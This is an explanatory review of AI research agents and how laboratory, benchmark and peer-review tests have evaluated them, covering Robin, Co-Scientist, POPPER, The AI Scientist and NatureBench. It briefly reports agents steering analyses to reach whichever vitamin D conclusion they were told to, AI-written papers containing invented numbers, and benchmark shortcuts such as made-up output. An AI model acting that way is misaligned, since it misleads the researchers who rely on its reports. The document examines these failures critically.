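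FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. Earlier proposals concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and other diseases of the retina. The team said it would have been very difficult to reach the hypothesis without its agents, but conceded that this was not a "move 37" moment, like the Go program AlphaGo's surprising move in 2016. Andrew White, FutureHouse's head of science, argued that when people call an idea obvious in retrospect, they believe it, and added that what matters is whether it helps patients.

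Much of the idea was already in print. The preprint traces Robin's choice of Y-27632 to a single paper reporting that the compound improved phagocytosis in retinal pigment cells from human donors. It also cites a 2021 study by Mao and Finnemann, who restored phagocytosis in retinal pigment cells that lacked an important receptor by blocking the enzyme that Y-27632 inhibits. The screening strategy also had a precedent in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020), which screened for substances that make these cells engulf more fragments of light-sensing cells.

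Robin still had to connect a drug's known effect on a function with a disease in which that function declines. This is a short step, though useful if nobody had taken it, and FutureHouse's narrow claim of novelty is compatible with the earlier work. White's answer is about usefulness, and it depends on evidence that does not exist yet. KL001 may be the more original proposal, since both the compound and the mechanism appear to be new to the disease.

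Researchers had already seen Y-27632 increase phagocytosis in these cells, so a positive result was likely and they could learn less from it. More importantly, no result in this assay could have refuted the medical hypothesis that increasing phagocytosis slows dry macular degeneration. A negative result would only have ruled out a drug. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to increase phagocytosis in animals or patients and see whether the disease progresses more slowly than in an untreated group.

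### The argument for adversarial experiments

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) makes the strongest general criticism of AI-assisted research on this point. It first compares data analysis with programming, where agents have been very successful. When an agent writes a faulty program, the program crashes or fails a test and the agent has to change it, so each attempt rules something out. An agent analysing a fixed dataset can change which people to include, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use, and many of the combinations will be defensible. None of these changes adds a measurement, so the number of plausible explanations grows and nothing eliminates the false ones.

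To demonstrate this, they gave two agents the same data from a US health survey for 2017–2018. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent found that the depression score was 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second found practically no difference (p = 0.855).

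The two results conflict less than they appear to. The second agent reported its result per nanomole. Per 10 nanomoles, its estimate is 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval is more than twice as wide as the first agent's and includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to detect or rule out a relationship that small. The depression score runs from 0 to 27, and a difference of 0.045 points would hardly matter to a patient. Still, a reader who saw only one of the papers these agents could have written would get the wrong impression.

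The demonstration shows that agents can do this on request, but not how often they would with neutral instructions, because both agents were told to reach a particular conclusion. Fa and Culjak worry that publishing incentives have a similar effect, since journals prefer positive results and an agent can keep trying analyses at almost no cost.

One proposal is a "falsification-first" standard for claims that rest on existing data. Anyone who uses an agent to make such a claim should also use it to try to disprove the claim, by proposing other explanations and running the checks most likely to expose an error. Researchers would report those attempts in the paper, and journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis so that reviewers' agents could look for errors too. Readers should treat a finding as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

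### Evidence that agents propose untestable hypotheses

Ding and colleagues make a related criticism in their survey of the "verification gap", the difference between what research agents produce and what anyone can check. They say that agents write hypotheses that sound scientific but imply no particular experiment. Systems that check for testability usually look at the wording, such as whether the hypothesis is specific and names a measurable outcome. They seldom check that the agent has identified a comparison that would show whether the hypothesis is true.

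The main evidence is a 2026 benchmark by Lew and colleagues, which gives models different amounts of information about a study. Models given only a topic and a research question propose hypotheses that differ from what the study found, and their hypotheses get closer to the findings as they receive more details of the experiment. Ding and colleagues infer that an agent often doesn't know which design would test its idea until someone supplies most of that design. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the benchmark measures agreement with a known conclusion, and a wrong hypothesis can still be testable. The experimental details may also reveal the answer.

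The survey identifies other weaknesses in the experiments agents design. An agent may change the method, the data and the settings all at once, then credit its own idea for the improvement. It may also run an experiment once and treat the result as typical, without estimating how much results vary. An experiment with these faults can't test a hypothesis that a better experiment could.

Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, mostly for computing and machine learning. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Nine systems ran a closed loop. Seven of these loops reran a procedure mechanically, and the only evidence that an eighth worked came from its developers. The single loop with outside validation belonged to a system that predates language models. The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues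 warn that a second reader agreed with the first less often about how autonomous the systems were than about what the developers had released.

These figures support the claim that outsiders often can't check the work, but they don't measure how many hypotheses are untestable. To find that out, experts would have to take a sample of AI proposals and try to write down a feasible result that would refute each one. They would need to do the same for human proposals, since people also write vague hypotheses and run experiments with too few samples.

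### The best reply

If agents reduce the work of analysing data, they also reduce the work of trying to refute a finding. Fa and Culjak accept this, and their proposal depends on it. Researchers have long known that they should try to break their own findings, but each extra check took time away from writing the next paper. An agent can run those checks in an afternoon, so researchers now have little excuse for omitting them.

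Huang and colleagues built a system called POPPER in 2025 that does part of this work. It derives consequences that should hold if a hypothesis is true, tests them one after another and combines the evidence. Simply running tests until one succeeds would produce too many false positives, so POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 when there is no real effect. One standard conversion is

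e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and two such results multiply to 25. If there is no real effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many valid tests the system runs, so 25 is enough to accept the hypothesis at the usual standard. In a comparison, POPPER judged hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians trained to PhD level and took a fraction of the time.

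POPPER still works only with existing databases, and the statistics can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. In one of its errors, it found a significant link between DNA variants and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and wrongly treated this as evidence that the gene was involved. An experiment that altered the gene might have exposed the mistake.

Fa and Culjak go too far when they call experiments the only reliable way to narrow down hypotheses. Astronomers reject theories from observation alone, and epidemiologists can use natural experiments, such as a policy that changes in one region but not in a neighbouring one. An agent needs data that could contradict its hypothesis and that it has not already used to form that hypothesis. A new experiment is often the best source, particularly for questions about cause and effect, but data from a separate group of patients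 can sometimes be enough.

Robin also partly counters the claim that agents only produce stories. It proposed drugs, received measurements that could have counted against them and used the results to choose the next ones. Zitnik expects this approach to develop into a system that continually reviews its hypotheses against new results and records which result came from which hypothesis, while scientists decide which experiments to run. This is difficult because biological feedback is sparse, slow and noisy.

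Fa and Culjak expect their problem to be temporary for a similar reason. Once agents control automated laboratories, they can design a decisive experiment, run it and revise their beliefs. This should help first with questions that a robot can test in a dish, such as whether ripasudil still works better than Y-27632 at the same dose. Finding out whether either drug slows vision loss would still take a long trial in patients, however quickly an agent designed it.

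## What laboratory tests of AI proposals have shown

Laboratories have tested AI proposals on leukaemia cells, miniature livers, yeast, diamonds and semiconductor films, and most of the published results are positive. In some studies people chose which proposals to test and did the laboratory work, while in the diamond study agents did nearly everything except build the apparatus. A success is therefore better evidence about the AI system in some studies than in others.

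### Leukaemia drugs and hit rates

Google used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing cancer of the blood and bone marrow. Specialists chose candidates from its ranked list, and scientists tested them on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Some of the drugs inhibited the cells at concentrations realistic in patients. The concentration matters because almost any drug will stop cells from growing at a high enough dose.

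Untreated cells in such an experiment show only whether a drug works. To find out whether Co-Scientist is good at choosing drugs, researchers also need to run the same test on a comparison group of drugs chosen in another way. Otherwise the hit rate (the share of tested proposals that succeed) is hard to interpret. Many cancer drugs slow the growth of many kinds of cancer cell, so even a random selection from a catalogue of cancer drugs might produce several hits.

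Small numbers make the comparison harder. Suppose, to take an invented example, that three of an AI system's five picks succeed, and so do three of ten drugs drawn at random from the same library. The hit rates are 60% and 30%, so the system looks twice as good as chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the system has no skill. In that case the six hits could be any six of the 15 drugs, and the probability that at least three of them are among the system's five is

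p = [C(5,3) C(10,3) + C(5,4) C(10,2) + C(5,5) C(10,1)] / C(15,6) = 1,435 / 5,005 ≈ 0.29

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the system's favour. A system with no skill would do this well 29% of the time. If the laboratory ran four times as many tests and got the same hit rates, 12 of 20 against 12 of 40, p would fall to about 0.03.

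The right comparison group depends on what the laboratory wants to know. Random picks show whether the system beats chance, which is a low standard for a tool that draws on the literature. Specialists' picks show whether it adds anything to what the laboratory could already do. Picks from a single prompt to an ordinary chatbot would show whether the benefits of a multi-agent system justify the extra computation.

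### Liver scarring

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested drug targets chosen by a human alongside those suggested by Co-Scientist. The researchers were looking for drugs against the scar tissue that builds up in chronically injured livers. They asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter the activity of genes without changing the DNA sequence, might contribute to scarring. Its answer included three drug targets: a family of enzymes called HDACs and the proteins DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, a co-author, chose two other epigenomic targets after reviewing the literature.

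The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, small clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. The cells in these organoids glow when they produce collagen, the main material of scars. The team added a drug together with TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring, and measured the glow over the following days. A second dye showed how many cells were present, so the team could tell if a drug reduced scarring only by poisoning the tissue. Some organoids received neither TGFβ nor a drug, and others received TGFβ alone. The positive controls, three types of drug that had blocked scarring in the team's earlier work, blocked it again.

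| Target | Who proposed it | Drugs tested | Effect on scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked it |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked it |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did (Fisher's test, p = 0.30). Even if all three of Co-Scientist's targets had worked, p would have been 0.10, so the comparison was too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better targets. Counted by drug, four of Co-Scientist's five worked and neither of Peltz's two did (p = 0.14), but this overstates the evidence because three of the four successful drugs act on the same protein, BRD4. BRD4 also had more chances to succeed, because it was tested with three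 drugs and each of Peltz's targets with only one.

The choice of test may also have mattered. Peltz picked EZH2 partly because drugs against it had reduced liver scarring in two types of mouse experiment. The drugs failed in the human organoids, so either the mice or the organoids must be a poor guide to the drugs or the disease. Guan and colleagues point out that mice and people may differ in how scars form, which would make the organoids the better guide. But until someone tests an EZH2 drug in patients, it is unclear whether Peltz chose a poor target or a drug that works failed in the organoids.

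The evidence for the drugs' effects is better than the evidence about who chose the drugs. The team repeated the measurements in several separately prepared batches and checked them with a stain that colours collagen directly, so the result doesn't depend on the fluorescent label. The stained organoids also contained more healthy liver cells after treatment. Vorinostat, a cancer drug already approved in the US, reduced TGFβ's effects on DNA packing in the cells by 91%.

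### A yeast laboratory with a closed loop

Co-Scientist passed its ideas to people, but Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected language models to its robot Eve. Brunnsåker, Gower, Naval and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* that language models often struggle with logical structures, so they gave their agents a framework of logical rules, fixed vocabularies for biological terms and limits on what the laboratory could do. This framework restores some of the logical grounding that Adam had.

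The agents worked on baker's yeast, using information people supplied about its genome, metabolism and previous studies. The system proposed questions, recommended experiments, interpreted the outcomes and used them to revise its ideas. Automated equipment grew the yeast, and a second platform measured many of the small molecules in the cells at once. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system made new discoveries with minimal human intervention. King says people are still needed to set research priorities, judge the broader significance of results and provide ethical oversight.

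Wik's article, published by Chalmers, does not report how many hypotheses the system tested or how many failed. The article is good evidence that a language-model system can run a closed loop in biology, but readers can't use it to judge how well the system chooses experiments. King's group did report those numbers for Adam. A yeast laboratory is also one of the cheapest places to run a comparison group, because a robot already growing hundreds of cultures can add some randomly chosen experiments.

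### Agents that rejected their own result

At the Institute of Science Tokyo, agents also chose the research question. Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues assembled the apparatus and set operating limits, which a safety agent enforced (*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, 2026). Other agents proposed questions, checked the mathematics, wrote the control software and took the measurements. A lead agent acting as principal investigator decided what could go ahead.

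Over about 30 hours, the lead agent rejected 75 proposals because their results were already known, their logic was faulty, their questions were too minor or they couldn't be tested. The proposing agents couldn't see each other's work, yet they kept returning to the same few ideas, which accounted for 52 of the first 56 new proposals. When another agent told them to avoid those ideas, the next nine proposals went in seven new directions. Keeping a list of exhausted ideas may therefore be an easy way to get more variety from a single model. Nobody tested the rejected proposals, so it isn't known how many good ones the lead agent threw away.

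The question it finally accepted was a revision of an idea it had rejected earlier. It concerned defects in diamond where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. Electrons at these defects have a property called spin, which researchers can rotate with microwave pulses and read with light. An instrument measures many defects at once, and each responds slightly differently to the same pulse, so the signal is an average over unknown errors. The agents' question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the average response to any sequence of up to L pulses. The pulses were identical except for their phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which each one starts.

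The accepted proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements would always be enough. The lead agent then proved that the exact minimum is

L² + 1

For three pulses, this reduces the number of calibrations from 91 to 10. The proof shows that every possible response to a sequence of L pulses is a weighted sum of L² + 1 basic ones, so measuring that many independent responses determines all the others. With fewer, two diamonds could give the same results in every calibration and still respond differently to an unmeasured sequence. The reduction grows with the length of the sequence. If each pulse after the first can have one of five phases, there are 3,125 six-pulse sequences, but 37 calibrations are enough to predict the responses to all of them.

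The law assumes that each spin keeps the same errors throughout a sequence. An agent tested this assumption on a supercomputer by adding hidden rotations between the pulses. In a six-pulse test, the prediction error stayed around the measurement noise level as long as these rotations were no larger than about 1.2 degrees.

The first experimental design would not have tested the law, because ordinary interpolation (filling in a curve between measured points) would have made the same prediction. The design used 14 calibration measurements to predict four target measurements, but nine of the 14 were enough to determine the answer by interpolation. The lead agent rejected this design and replaced it with one that used ten calibrations, only five of them with three pulses. Interpolation from those five predicts that a certain combination of the four target measurements equals zero, while the law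 predicts a clearly positive value.

Before the measurements, the lead agent set ten criteria for accuracy and ruled that a run would be inconclusive if any control failed. The first run met all ten criteria, but the controls failed. For these controls, the agents shifted the phase of every pulse by the same amount, which should have left the signal unchanged. The lead agent declared the run inconclusive. The agent in charge of the experiment found that the signal had drifted up 7.6% during the morning, then jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. The experiment alternated between two programs that ran at different times, so the drift affected them differently.

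The agents kept the criteria and changed the procedure. A short trial run failed the controls again, but a second, which switched the phases within a single program, passed. The final six-hour run, with the sequences in random order, passed all the criteria and controls. The combined signal was 40.0 ± 0.4 in the experiment's units, compared with the law's prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

This is the most convincing test of an AI scientist's own idea among the studies here, because the rival explanation predicted a different result and the agents threw out a result that agreed with their theory. But the experiment supports the law only for three-pulse sequences on one apparatus, and other laboratories have yet to repeat it. The claim that fewer calibrations would not be enough rests on the proof, which the experiment didn't test. The lead agent also helped choose the rival methods its law was compared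 with, and an expert might have suggested a stronger one. Mansouri and colleagues attribute the system's judgement to agents criticising one another, but they would need to compare it with a single agent under the same rules to show that the division into roles made the difference.

### Recipes for materials and patterns in bacteria

In August 2026 Google extended Co-Scientist from proposing hypotheses to helping with experiments. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes work by Schmidgall and a large Google team in materials science, biology and computing. In the most ambitious physical experiment, Co-Scientist was asked to design a safe way to make an MXene, a type of material made of sheets only a few atoms thick, using a partly automated reactor that deposits solids from hot gases. Its recipe produced a layered material with important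 similarities to a known MXene of titanium and carbon, but the team has yet to confirm where the atoms are, so the material may or may not be the intended one.

Co-Scientist also took only minutes to adapt recipes for three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, to a particular laboratory's equipment. Each recipe produced a layer one molecule thick at the first attempt. Researchers already knew how to make all three materials, so the result is evidence of practical skill more than of new ideas. Three trials also give only a rough estimate of how reliable the recipes are. If each had a 37% chance of working, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time. The laboratory could have measured how much Co-Scientist helped by also testing published recipes without adapting them, or recipes adapted by an experienced researcher.

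The bacterial work tested predictions about *E. coli* that researchers had engineered to form different patterns as they spread, depending on the dose of IPTG, a chemical that switches on the added genes. From a small number of images, Co-Scientist predicted the patterns across a range of doses. Its predictions matched measurements that the researchers had not published, which avoids the risk that the model had already read the answer. However, if the predicted doses lay between those in the images, a simple curve through the known points might have done just as well. The lead agent in Tokyo rejected its first experiment for that reason.

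### Findings from existing data

OpenScientist, an open-source system for biomedical research, searches the literature and analyses data to answer scientists' questions. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had experts evaluate it in four case studies. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in November, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, covers five. The four cases in the first version involved only data analysis. They are included here mainly because readers may take "validated" to mean that somebody ran an experiment.

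In the first case, OpenScientist compared blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. It found that %p-tau217, a measure of one form of the protein tau, was the best predictor of whether a brain scan would show deposits of amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the disease. The researchers had specified the analysis in advance, so the system couldn't try many versions and report the best. In the second case, it used proteins in the blood to predict how long people would live. Its model was about as accurate as published ones and, according to the *Nature Medicine* version, also worked on a group of people whose data had been withheld from it.

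In the third case, OpenScientist analysed gene activity in individual neurons that contained tangles of tau, and suggested that tau disturbs the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments in which cells break down waste. Gene activity is only indirect evidence for this. A laboratory would have to measure lysosome acidity in neurons with and without tangles, then change the amount of tau to find out which causes the other.

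The fourth case, on multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer), had the best control. OpenScientist generated hypotheses from one dataset, and the researchers checked them in a separate group of patients. They also gave the system randomised data, which should contain no real relationships. Roberts and colleagues report that the system distinguished the real signals from the randomised controls. This addresses the risk that a system will find a convincing pattern in any data, but it doesn't show whether OpenScientist finds better hypotheses than a statistician would. Roberts and colleagues also say the analyses took minutes instead of weeks or months, which would be useful even if a statistician would have found the same things.

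### Expert selection and missing failures

Specialists who choose which of an AI system's proposals to test can greatly raise its reported hit rate. Suppose a system proposes 30 drugs, of which six would work. If specialists recognise the better ones and choose five, and three work, the study will report a hit rate of 60%, although only 20% of the drugs on the list would work. The same specialists might have done equally well with 30 drugs from a review article. In their survey of 28 research systems, Xu and colleagues reflect this by classing Co-Scientist as software that makes proposals and recording any physical follow-up separately.

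A laboratory can separate the AI system's contribution from the specialists' by mixing its proposals with proposals from other sources and having specialists choose among them without knowing where each came from. It can also test a few of the system's top-ranked proposals without asking the specialists. Neither step changes how well the leukaemia drugs work, so a laboratory that only wants a treatment has little reason to do either, but both are useful to someone deciding whether to use the system for the next disease.

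Unreported failures can also inflate a system's hit rate. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) began to offer Co-Scientist to individual researchers through an experimental tool, and a developer has little reason to publicise its system's failures. If 40 laboratories each test one proposal with a 10% chance of success, about four will succeed. If only those four report their results, the system will appear to be right every time.

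Filippo Menolascina at the University of Edinburgh asked Co-Scientist why resmetirom, a new drug for a common liver disease called MASH, helps only a small share of eligible patients. The system proposed that a group of proteins called the NLRP3 inflammasome links inflammation with metabolism in the disease, which might justify combining two drugs. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) reports that an experiment later verified the hypothesis, but doesn't describe the experiment, the size of the effect or how many other hypotheses Menolascina's team tested. The finding may be correct, but without these details it can't be used to estimate how often Co-Scientist is right.

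The liver-fibrosis and diamond studies are much better in this respect. Guan and colleagues report the toxic DNMT1 drug as well as the successes, and Mansouri and colleagues describe the rejected proposals, the run that failed its controls and the trial run that failed afterwards. Other laboratories could do the same by publishing their list of proposals before testing them, so that readers could count any that never appeared in the results.

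### From cells to patients

Even a drug that clearly works in a dish may be useless in a patient. The leukaemia experiments couldn't show whether enough of a drug would reach the cancer cells in a patient's bone marrow, how soon the cancer would become resistant or how much the drug would harm healthy blood cells. Robin's drugs for eye disease are at a similar stage, since researchers have tested them only in cells.

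The liver organoids resemble a human organ more closely than a single type of cell does, but they leave out important parts of the disease. Guan and colleagues identified 16 groups of cells in them, all from the liver's own tissue, its connective tissue or its blood vessels. None were immune cells, which may contribute to scarring in patients. The scientists also added each drug at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so they tested whether the drugs prevent new scars. Most patients already have scars when they are diagnosed. A simple next experiment would be to add vorinostat after the scars have formed.

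Starting with an approved drug saves time because doctors already know its main side effects. But a side effect that is acceptable in a cancer treatment may be unacceptable in a drug that someone with liver disease would take for years. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver scarring looked promising in laboratory tests, then failed in clinical trials because they were unsafe or didn't work. They blame poor laboratory models and hope that their organoids will predict the outcome better. They could check this by testing the failed drugs on the organoids and seeing whether the results would have ruled them out.

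## AI systems that do machine learning research

Machine learning is the field that builds programs that learn from data, and its experiments are themselves programs. An agent that proposes an experiment can therefore also write the code, run it and analyse the results, often within hours. Testing a drug on liver organoids, by contrast, takes people, living tissue and days of measurement. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) say they chose machine learning because its experiments typically take place entirely on a computer. The field also has public datasets with agreed scoring methods, so a program can check whether a new method does better than an old one, although a higher score doesn't show that the comparison was fair or that the question was worth asking.

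### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist was the first widely known system to cover the whole research process. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with university researchers and described it in a preprint, *The AI Scientist* (2024). *Nature* published the account by Lu and colleagues in March 2026. The system can start from a template, a working program that a person supplies, or write its own code for a broad topic.

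The system begins by building an archive of ideas. In each round of the template mode, a language model writes variations on the ideas in the archive and adds them to it. Each entry contains a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores for how interesting, new and feasible the idea is.

The system then uses its Semantic Scholar filter to remove ideas that are too close to existing work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested this filter by disguising 95 recent papers as 380 new proposals. The filter rejected all 380 when it was given a list of up to 20 papers that included the original, and 91 when the original was missing from the list. It also rejected 52% of 400 AI-written ideas that researchers later pursued, so it may discard many good ideas. That figure is approximate, because a language model classified which ideas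 had been pursued, and an idea qualified if later papers contained just one of its contributions.

With a template, the system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. A coding assistant edits the code and gets up to four more attempts if the program crashes. Without a template, the system searches a tree in which each node is one version of the experiment, with its code and results. It expands several nodes at once, trying to repair versions that failed and improve versions that worked. A language model chooses which working versions to develop, based on their scores, how training went and the quality of their graphs.

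This search has four stages. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Because the search favours high scores, it is more likely to keep a version that did well by luck. The system therefore also reruns experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary.

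A model that can read images checks the graphs. If a graph is misleading or has unclear labels, the system marks that version of the experiment as faulty, as it does after a crash. Finally, a language model writes the paper from the experimental notes and graphs, searches for related work and revises the draft. A full run without a template takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### The automated reviewer

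The AI Scientist also reviews its own papers. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, comparing its decisions with the conference's own. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the percentage of rejected papers that it also rejects.

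The score was 66% for papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers, but they and the model made opposite kinds of error.

| Reviewer | Agreement on accepted papers | Agreement on rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
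| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, so its approval is weak evidence that a paper is good. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

They also used the reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Scores rose when the system ran on newer language models and when it tried more versions of each experiment. The papers may well have improved, but as with Co-Scientist's rising Elo ratings, the evidence comes from one language model scoring another's work.

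### The peer-review trial

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop held alongside the main ICLR 2025 conference, with the agreement of the conference leadership and the workshop's organisers. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers about the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

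One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. This was above the average acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had decided in advance to do with any accepted paper, because researchers had not yet agreed on whether such work should be published alongside human-written papers. EMEA Tribune's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* notes that the paper therefore skipped the final review, in which the organisers could still have rejected it.

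People did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and correctly implemented those ideas, and correct formatting. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said this made Sakana's claim "a bit misleading". Lu and colleagues reply that without the selection, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. This is a fair answer to whether the system can write an acceptable workshop paper. Guzdial's objection matters more for how often it does so, since a user without expert help would have to find the good papers among the bad ones.

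The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three ordinary submissions had a 70% chance, about two would get in, and the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

One success in three is no better than a typical human result at this workshop, and it came after people had removed weaker papers. The team itself judged one of the three papers good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The trial shows that the system could produce a complete paper that specialists judged good enough for a modest venue, which no earlier system had clearly done. It shows much less about whether the finding was correct or important, because reviewers mostly judge what the paper reports. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) also checks the system's code and logs to find flaws that a finished paper can hide.

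### An independent test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of the AI Scientist, which always needed a template. They asked it to find ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Preparing the template took 15 hours, and they also had to supply two starting ideas, so the system was less autonomous than they had expected from Sakana's publicity.

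The system added ten ideas and labelled all 12 as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way of splitting up training data. Liu and colleagues found that their filter was too strict, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests differed. Liu and colleagues used a 2026 model and gave the filter a short list of relevant papers. Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the filter had to find earlier work itself with keyword searches.

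Coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments. In another, the system was supposed to test four values of a setting but used the same value every time. It also did not rerun the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared to be an improvement when it could not have been one. Four of the seven finished papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four that a conference had accepted, so this early reviewer was much harsher than the one in the *Nature* study.

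Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that each paper took only about $6 and 3.5 hours of human work. They tested one small dataset with a model from 2024, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### What later versions changed

The AI Scientist-v2, which wrote the workshop papers, removed the need for a template and introduced the tree search. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana's third version, which adds more checks. One agent must state a falsifiable hypothesis and the conditions for a proper test before another agent runs anything. When the system sets up its own task, it uses separate data for the search and the final evaluation, so a lucky result is less likely to survive. After the search, agents run further comparisons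 on the winning method. The writing agent must link its claims to the underlying results, and an independent agent looks for overstated claims.

These changes address several of the faults that Beel and colleagues found. A paper written with a development version of the system was accepted at the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026, but people steered the research and made limited edits, so the acceptance is evidence that the system is useful as an assistant. Working alone, the system also produced an optimisation method that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard algorithm, on five of seven unfamiliar control tasks. Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous agents still tend to stay close to familiar ideas and pursue small gains in the score.

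In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google (2026) report larger gains from a system that reproduces the best existing methods for a problem, tries new ones and revises its paper in response to simulated reviews. It beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent leading papers, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. In an audit, the scores in the system's papers held up when the code was rerun, and none of the papers' 1,814 references was invented.

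The papers also received higher average ratings than accepted conference papers, but the ratings came from two automated reviewers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that one of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own. The 86 improvements are better evidence because they are based on measured performance. They show that an AI system can often improve on recent methods once the original researchers have defined the problem and the score.

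### NatureBench

Machine learning is also a tool in biology, chemistry and physics, and *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match published results there. Its developers started with about 5,500 papers from ten Nature-family journals, published between 2022 and 2025, and turned 90 of them into tasks. The tasks include predicting properties of proteins and analysing data from single cells. An agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method. It has four hours and usually one graphics processor, and it cannot search the web. It can submit answers repeatedly and see its scores, but not the correct answers.

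The tasks use 81 different main measures, so the benchmark converts each result into a relative gap:

g = d × (m − s) / |s|

Here m is the agent's score, s is the published score, and d is 1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are. For tasks with several datasets, g is the average across them. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and clearly surpasses it if g is above 0.1. Another model checks each run for shortcuts, such as made-up output, and disqualifies any run in which it finds one.

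| Model | Clearly surpasses the paper | Matches or surpasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.8% | 47.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.1% | 13.3% |

These are six of the 12 models tested, and developers have since released stronger ones. Claude Opus 4.7 often came close when it missed, and its median result was 0.7% below the published one.

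The share of matches is easier to interpret than the share of clear improvements. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.95, even a perfect score of 1 gives a g of only 0.05, so no agent could clearly surpass it. If the same task were scored by error rate, reducing it from 0.05 to 0.04 would give a g of 0.2 and count as a clear improvement.

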